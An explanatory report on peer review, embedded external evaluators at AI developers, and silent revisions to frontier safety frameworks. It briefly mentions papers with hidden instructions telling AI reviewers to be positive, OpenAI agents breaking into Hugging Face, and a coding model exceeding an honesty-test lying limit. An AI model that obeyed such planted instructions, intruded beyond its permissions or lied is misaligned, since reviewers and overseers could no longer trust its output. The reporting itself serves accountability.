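arXiv has required computer science surveys and position papers (which argue for a view instead of reporting new results) to pass peer review before submission since October 2025, when it published *Attention Authors*. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, because language models had made them easy to produce. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. Moderators had never taken many such papers, but had made exceptions for interesting ones by known researchers.

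arXiv's rule exempts papers with new results, and 404 Media corrected its first story, which had made the rule look broader. Even so, the rule affects AI policy more than most subjects because so much of the writing in that field is arguments and surveys. A paper about a bill may be useless by the time a referee has read it. Authors in a young field may have no suitable journal, and arXiv does not accept review at a conference workshop as a substitute. The rule also seems inconsistent with the purpose of a preprint site, which is to share work before review.

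In arXiv's defence, its moderators could not referee hundreds of surveys a month, and authors can still publish elsewhere. But requiring outside review only helps if the journals review carefully. Some will publish almost anything for a fee, so moderators still have to decide which journals' acceptance counts.

### How much peer review improves a paper

Peer review seems to make papers slightly more complete. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro et al., 2020) scored papers on whether they gave the details readers need to judge a study. Peer-reviewed articles included about 5 percentage points more of these details than preprints did. The difference was about the same between preprints and their own published versions. However, a paper can include all of these details and still describe a bad experiment.

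Reviewers also miss most of the serious errors in a paper. Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* a paper with nine major errors planted in it (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). The reviewers found 2.58 on average, or 29%. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of spotting an error, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 36%. The real figure is probably higher, because reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

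Decisions on whole papers are inconsistent too. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Roughly half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were entirely AI-generated. Some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive.

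AI does better as an open addition to human review. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 submissions for 2026 one labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, especially finding technical errors. The AI was worse at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. In 2025, ICLR used AI to send reviewers private suggestions about vague or mistaken comments in their drafts. Of those who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

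### A journal for alignment research

MacKinlay and Riedel, the editors of the planned Alignment journal, blame much bad reviewing on incentives. Reviewers usually work unpaid and anonymously, so they lose little by being late or careless. Experts who criticise work on forums get no credit for it from academic institutions.

The editors plan to pay reviewers. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page and doubles for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline, so an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks, would earn $1,200. The editors think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, and compare it with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. They acknowledge that payment could create new conflicts of interest, for example if editors favoured their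 friends or reviewers suspected that positive reports earned more.

For each accepted paper, one reviewer would earn about $300 more by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. Readers would learn much more from this than from acceptance alone. The journal would also publish reviewers' names by default, which would put their reputations at stake. However, authors who cannot get an abstract changed may withdraw the paper, so readers may never see the harshest abstracts.

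The journal intends to use AI to flag checkable errors before review and to find reviewers in neighbouring fields. Reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it did not sway them.

In early 2026, the journal had a four-member advisory board and enough money for its first year, but was still looking for founding editors. It expected its first submissions in April at the earliest. The editors had tried payments and reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, with little conflict between authors and reviewers. The journal will start with theoretical and conceptual research, so it would not help readers of system cards.

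Paying reviewers also does not quickly produce more experts. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, describes one case on its discussion page *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026). In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in a widely read forum post that a common method of training AI models might be near its effective limit. He had inferred this from companies' charts with redacted axes. Six months later nobody had independently audited his calculations, newer research had changed the evidence, and The Unjournal was asking whether an evaluation was still worthwhile.

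### Anthropic's rules for reviewing risk reports

Companies seldom send their safety documents to a journal, but some invite reviewers of their own choosing. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to work towards regular reviews, which it calls an experiment.

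The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill part of the gap. Since version 3.2, it has been able to request a review of any risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But such a review may be private, in which case readers would learn nothing from it.

Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous AI capabilities and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the individual reviewers nor their superiors may be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers see the whole report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, but Anthropic may divide the sections among several of them. Anthropic asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then, so the review causes little delay but may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it will try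 to move the review earlier.

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it also largely decides whether a review is compulsory. Its August 2026 risk report shows how close that decision can be. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

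METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only a reviewer with access to the private report could have told readers this.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

Outside testers have often had little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples from developers' and testers' reports. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

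More time with the finished model would not address every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Its example is the break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which started much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

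Anthropic moved toward outside review on 15 October. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

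Three weeks later, METR published a major assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but under broader redaction terms. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

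That concern is reasonable, but it changes what the review can give readers. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would an endorser's, although METR has seen far more than most endorsers do.

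According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work also took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. That is about half a year of one person's work on one question at one company, and METR had counted twelve companies with safety frameworks by the end of 2025.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Each has a defined task and receives the material OpenAI considers necessary for it. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. *Announcing an Embedded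 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell short. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz found this plausible but noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

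Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep things that employees would mention only in conversation out of the reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. That right at least lets Apollo tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

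| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewers | What they see | Who can redact or delay | What appears in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment journal (planned) | The journal's editors | The manuscript | Authors can withdraw the paper | The accepted paper and a reviewer abstract |
| Anthropic's policy on risk reports | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The full report, apart from legal redactions | Reviewers must leave out confidential information | A written review, unless it is private |
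| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Anthropic | About as much as the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact within agreed categories | METR's assessments and its view of the redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Material for an agreed task | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Findings, with an account of their limits where the terms allow it |

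Even a small redaction can matter. In 2025 METR reviewed the method OpenAI used to assess the risks of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. METR had recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds, and it compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how the company had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost a direct way to judge whether OpenAI had followed the advice.

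Reviews can change before publication. METR (2025) acknowledged that Anthropic's pilot risk report and the accompanying review both went through several revisions while the two organisations exchanged comments. For the February 2026 report, METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original. This is better practice because readers can see what the reviewers thought before Anthropic responded.

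### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

In all the company arrangements, the developer invites its own examiner. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can withdraw its examiner's access.

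The objection about authority is hard to answer without a law. The charge of bias is weaker, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed how Anthropic interpreted a threshold. METR also took no payment for the November assessment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic in the February and August reviews that the risk was low. METR's independence would face a much harder test if it found that Anthropic should stop a profitable release.

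Other evaluators have more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion before becoming one of OpenAI's assessors. That may be a sign of independence, but most of Goodfire's work there is helping OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

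### Checking whether a company kept its own rules

A reviewer can find that a model is safe without checking whether the company followed its own framework when releasing it. Compliance with the framework needs a separate check, because companies otherwise settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Gallagher describes several such disputes that the Midas Project recorded.

One case is xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on the MASK honesty test, above the company's 50% limit. MASK establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief. xAI argued that the limit did not cover coding models. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Her account of the rule includes no exception for coding models,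 so xAI's defence looks like an exception added afterwards. An outside reviewer could have decided the case without secret evidence, given the text of the rule, the score and the authority to make a ruling.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and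 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would depend on whether the model is capable of long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to measure. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI to clarify the rule before the release and to show what evidence it had that the model lacked this ability.

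Other disputes depend on facts that only the company knows. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which an embedded evaluator could probably have checked in an afternoon.

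An auditor is of limited use, though, if the company's own rules are vague or undemanding. Gallagher expects Anthropic would easily pass an audit against the separate compliance framework it wrote for legal purposes. She points to American accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator sets the standards, rather than the companies being audited. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for officials to set good technical standards. Gallagher thinks he is probably right, but does not want to leave the job to the companies either. She favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

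## Do developers' accounts of their revisions tell readers what changed?

An auditor can't check whether a company followed its safety framework without knowing what the framework required at the time. Readers need the same information to tell whether the company has since lowered its standards. Few of them will compare two long documents line by line, so they rely on the developer's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or a blog post. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) found that these accounts clearly identified only 36% of the material changes.

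### How the study worked

Zhu's collection holds 43 versions of the frameworks, including the nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Only seven of the twelve developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments. A commitment was any statement in which the company undertook to do something, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Statements such as "we test every model" counted as firm commitments, because the present tense in a policy describes a standing practice.

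The study checked each commitment in the older version against the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding list of recommendations. It also recorded new commitments. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" was therefore material. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" was also material, but dropping one from a list that began with "for example" was not, because the rule that the example illustrated still applied.

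The next step was to classify each material change by what someone who read only the developer's account would learn about it. A change was "announced" if the account showed that the commitment, or an identifiable group of commitments containing it, had changed, and in which direction. It was "partly announced" if the account named the commitment or group but not the direction or substance of the change. All other changes were "silent".

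Microsoft only partly announced one change in its 2026 revision. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and it now promises to do so at least every twelve. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the timetable changed, but not that the discussions could become half as frequent.

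People can reasonably disagree about whether such a change counts as silent, so Zhu calculated two rates. Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number that were silent. Then:

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

lenient silent revision rate = S / M

When OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only those OpenAI did not mention, is 24% (10 of 42).

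### What the accounts left out

Developers provided accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Across those eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
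| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
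| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

These totals understate the industry's silent changes because they leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting all 88 material changes in those revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. In one of those changes, made in June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying, which its coding model had exceeded in 2025, with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria".

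The totals also leave out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. A redline shows every edit, so Zhu gave these a rate of zero, then tested that assumption on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of 61 commitments, five had changed materially, and the redline marked all five. Anthropic's two written accounts clearly identified only three. They omitted a change to the rule for when a risk report must cover an internal model, and they mentioned a change in how the company uses internal feedback on these reports without giving its direction. Zhu judged that four of the five changes weakened the commitments, although Anthropic had called the update minor.

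It made little difference whether a developer wrote a narrative or an itemised list. The strict rate was 70% for narratives and 61% for lists, and a gap at least that large would appear about 13% of the time if the form had no effect. Length did not help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

Zhu puts more weight on the number of items in an account, because developers that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates. This evidence is weak, because the relationship almost disappears after allowing for how extensive each developer's revisions were. OpenAI and Microsoft both published one item for every 3.5 material changes, but their strict rates were 57% and 86%. How specific the items are probably matters more than how many there are.

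### Whether developers hide bad news

Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 75% of the material changes to existing text (230 of 306). That does not mean the frameworks became weaker overall. The figure excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to 48%. It also counts a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way but weakened it in another. The study did not weight commitments by importance, so losing a promise to pause training counts the same as losing a promise to hold a meeting.

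Developers were less likely to say which way a commitment had moved when they weakened it than when they strengthened it. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a strengthening. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be chance.

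Google DeepMind is the clearest example. In version 2.0 of its framework, one threshold applied if AI accelerated AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Across its two traced revisions, it clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings.

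Much of the overall gap comes from this one company. For the other developers combined, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Zhu notes that the gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons involve only two or four strengthenings. The evidence that developers in general say less about bad news is therefore suggestive at best.

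Zhu considers two explanations and does not infer a motive. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and lose sight of individual commitments. That would explain why accounts are patchy, but not why they report weakenings less well. Alternatively, organisations may prefer to describe what they have added rather than what they have loosened. This could happen without any intent to mislead, for instance if the staff who write the announcement are proud of the new measures.

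### An OpenAI footnote and a replaced Meta file

OpenAI's 2025 changelog had twelve numbered items, more than any other account in the study, but none mentioned footnote 6 of the new framework. Under this footnote, if a model is below the company's "High" danger threshold, models derived from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The exemption covers models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), fine-tuning (further training) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). It makes sense for a quantised copy, which is unlikely to be more capable than the original, but is riskier for fine-tuning, which can give a model new abilities.

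The changelog also didn't mention that OpenAI had dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing new models, leaving only an optional clause on third-party testing. But OpenAI did announce a more controversial change, that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. A company trying to hide bad news would have had more reason to leave out that change than the footnote.

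Meta made two material changes to its Frontier AI Framework without issuing a new version. Version 1.1 was dated 3 February 2025, but by 28 March the file had different text under the same label. Meta had removed the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered, so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the most capable existing ones. It had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the trigger for withholding a model.

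The other eight files that developers replaced in this way contained no material changes. Google DeepMind, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired broken text. But a reader has to compare the files to learn that the changes are harmless.

Meta was much more open about a bigger change a year later. Its changelog for version 2, published in April 2026, gives both the old rule and the new one in a single line: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'"

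### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the measure, settled the doubtful cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Zhu then had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 commitments where any run disagreed with the existing codes. A blind recoding of those 249 led to further corrections.

The checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate counts both categories, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore the better main figure to cite, though it includes changes that the developer partly disclosed.

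Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement with Zhu's codes was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so a different coder would probably change the result by a few percentage points without overturning it.

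All the coding models came from Anthropic, whose revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the main result, because the strict rate is 66% without Anthropic's changes. A bigger concern is that models from one company may misread a text in the same way, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Independent human coders could test this using the material Zhu has released.

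The coding rules were sometimes lenient toward developers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances, and version 3.0 dropped it. The company's post did not mention the removal, but Zhu counted it as announced because the post said the company was moving to more realistic unilateral commitments. Few readers would have inferred the removal from that statement.

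The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. A vague description of a group of three changed commitments can count as three failures or one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The zero rate for redlines follows from how the study defined disclosure, and Zhu's test covered only one short revision. The study also did not compare AI developers with companies in other industries. Banks or drug companies might describe changes to their policies just as poorly, in which case the problem would not be unique to AI.

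### Weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the project, and the revisions lowered both companies' scores on several criteria.

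xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. The August version says only that the company "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also said xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and in August this became "may notify".

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 said the company would update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Version 3.0 says it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The company also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and added that it may consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model would add beyond its competitors' models.

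The two studies aren't fully independent evidence about these revisions, because Zhu used several of the same examples to set the coding rules. Zhu's longer record shows that the trend can reverse. Google DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1, had ten strengthenings and six weakenings.

Stelling and colleagues suggest several innocent explanations for weaker wording. A company may have improved its internal practice while simplifying the public text. It may have learned that a commitment was badly designed, or decided to disclose less about a practice it still follows. Google DeepMind, for instance, could have removed the councils' names because it was reorganising them. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or lowered its standards without a changelog that gives reasons.

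Companies can fairly use these explanations to answer the charge that their models have become less safe, but the explanations are less useful against the charge that the companies have become less accountable. For example, if xAI still has outsiders test its safeguards, the tests may work as well as before, but stopping them would no longer break the company's framework.

In an updated version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for explaining version 3.0 of its policy at length. Anthropic explained why it was giving up its unilateral commitment to pause. But according to Zhu, it never mentioned that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The pause commitment was more important, but someone who read the whole explanation still would not have learned everything the policy no longer required.

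### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has regulated these revisions for "large" frontier developers since 1 January 2026, when the law known as SB 53 took effect. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

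Such a developer must review its framework at least once a year, and must publish and justify any material modification within thirty days. The section does not define a material modification, and it does not require the developer to list the changes or keep the old version online.

Other parts of the law may help slightly. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about its compliance with its own framework. A changelog that described a major loosening of the framework as a clarification might break this rule, but one that omitted the change would be harder to challenge. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

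The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets somewhat stricter rules for companies that sign it. Every update, material or not, needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year, it must also assess whether its framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it.

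The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Signatories send the AI Office each new version, so it could calculate a silent revision rate for all of them without any new law. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it noted that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks.

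So far there is no sign that the Californian law has made accounts of revisions more complete. In Zhu's study, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before the law took effect and 67% for the five published afterwards. With so few revisions, the increase may be due to chance, and the law may not cover all the developers in the second group.

### Justifying a change and listing it

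A company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. When Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" its timetable to align with regulation, it gave a good reason, but readers could not tell that the new commitment was weaker. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements twice a year. California and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft appears to have relaxed that promise to match the legal minimum.

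Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Meta's line about the "High" threshold would meet that requirement, but Google DeepMind's statement that it had "sharpened" its definitions would not. The list would also help outside auditors, because an auditor who has only the current framework will treat every unnoticed weakening as the normal standard.

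The work involved is a weak objection to listing every material change, though it is the most obvious one. At thirty words per change, a list of all 86 in Anthropic's version 3.0 would take about 2,600 words, less than a fifth of the length of the account the company published. The staff who draft a revision also know better than anyone what they changed.

A harder objection to answer is that companies would decide for themselves which changes were material and whether each one weakened the framework. The models in Zhu's study agreed closely about materiality, but they had detailed rules to follow, and the law provides no such rules. Whether a change weakens the framework can also be disputed. A developer that raises a danger threshold may sincerely believe that the old one measured the wrong thing, and would object to calling the change a weakening. A list could avoid this argument by quoting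 the old and new wording side by side.

A duty to list changes could also discourage companies from making specific promises. A developer with a hundred precise commitments would have to report many more changes than one with ten vague ones, and each reported weakening could bring bad press. Stelling and colleagues already find many frameworks too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. Such a duty would therefore work best alongside minimum requirements for a framework's content. However, Anthropic argued in December 2025 that federal transparency rules should be "flexible, lightweight" and able to adapt as practices improve.

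Companies might also comply in form only, for example by publishing a redline that leaves readers to find the important edits. Zhu recognises this danger but still says a redline would satisfy the proposed duty. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state the direction of each change, since Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 did not make the direction clear for two of the five changes. Even professional readers can miss edits in a redline. The first version of Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* did not mention the redline passage about the dropped promise on the next safety level.

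Alternatively, the law could require developers to keep every old version online and let outsiders list the changes. That is easier now that an AI model can produce a first draft of the comparison, as one did for Zhu. But a company can dismiss an outsider's list as a misreading, while it has to stand behind a list it published itself. The law could reasonably require developers both to keep old versions online and to publish their own lists. Keeping the old versions should come first, because nobody can check any list without them.

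### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic has two safety frameworks and keeps much better records for the one the law does not require. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where this differed from the law. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

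On paper, the compliance framework goes further than California requires. Anthropic promises in it to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. The changelog in the July 2026 version has four entries:

| Version | Date | What the changelog says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories; introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation |
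| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons; made minor changes in terminology |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated AI research threshold again, to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; made minor corrections |

The entry for version 1.1 covers the broadest change and is the least informative. Anthropic wrote that it had revised the tiers to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". This gives a reason for the revision, but readers cannot tell from it whether a model now has to be more or less dangerous to reach a given tier. To find out, they would need to compare versions 1 and 1.1, which were among the three that Anthropic had withdrawn by the time of Zhu's study.

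Readers can infer some of the later changes. Anthropic linked the July revision to version 3.4 of its voluntary policy and published a redline of that version, which probably shows edits to the research threshold similar to those in the July revision. Readers can't do the same for the March revision, which came six days after version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, because Anthropic published version 3.0 without a redline.

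The missing versions make it harder to establish what Anthropic had promised at a particular time. Someone checking whether the company complied with its framework in April 2026 would need version 1.1. A regulator might be able to get it from Anthropic, but a journalist or customer would have to find someone who had saved a copy.

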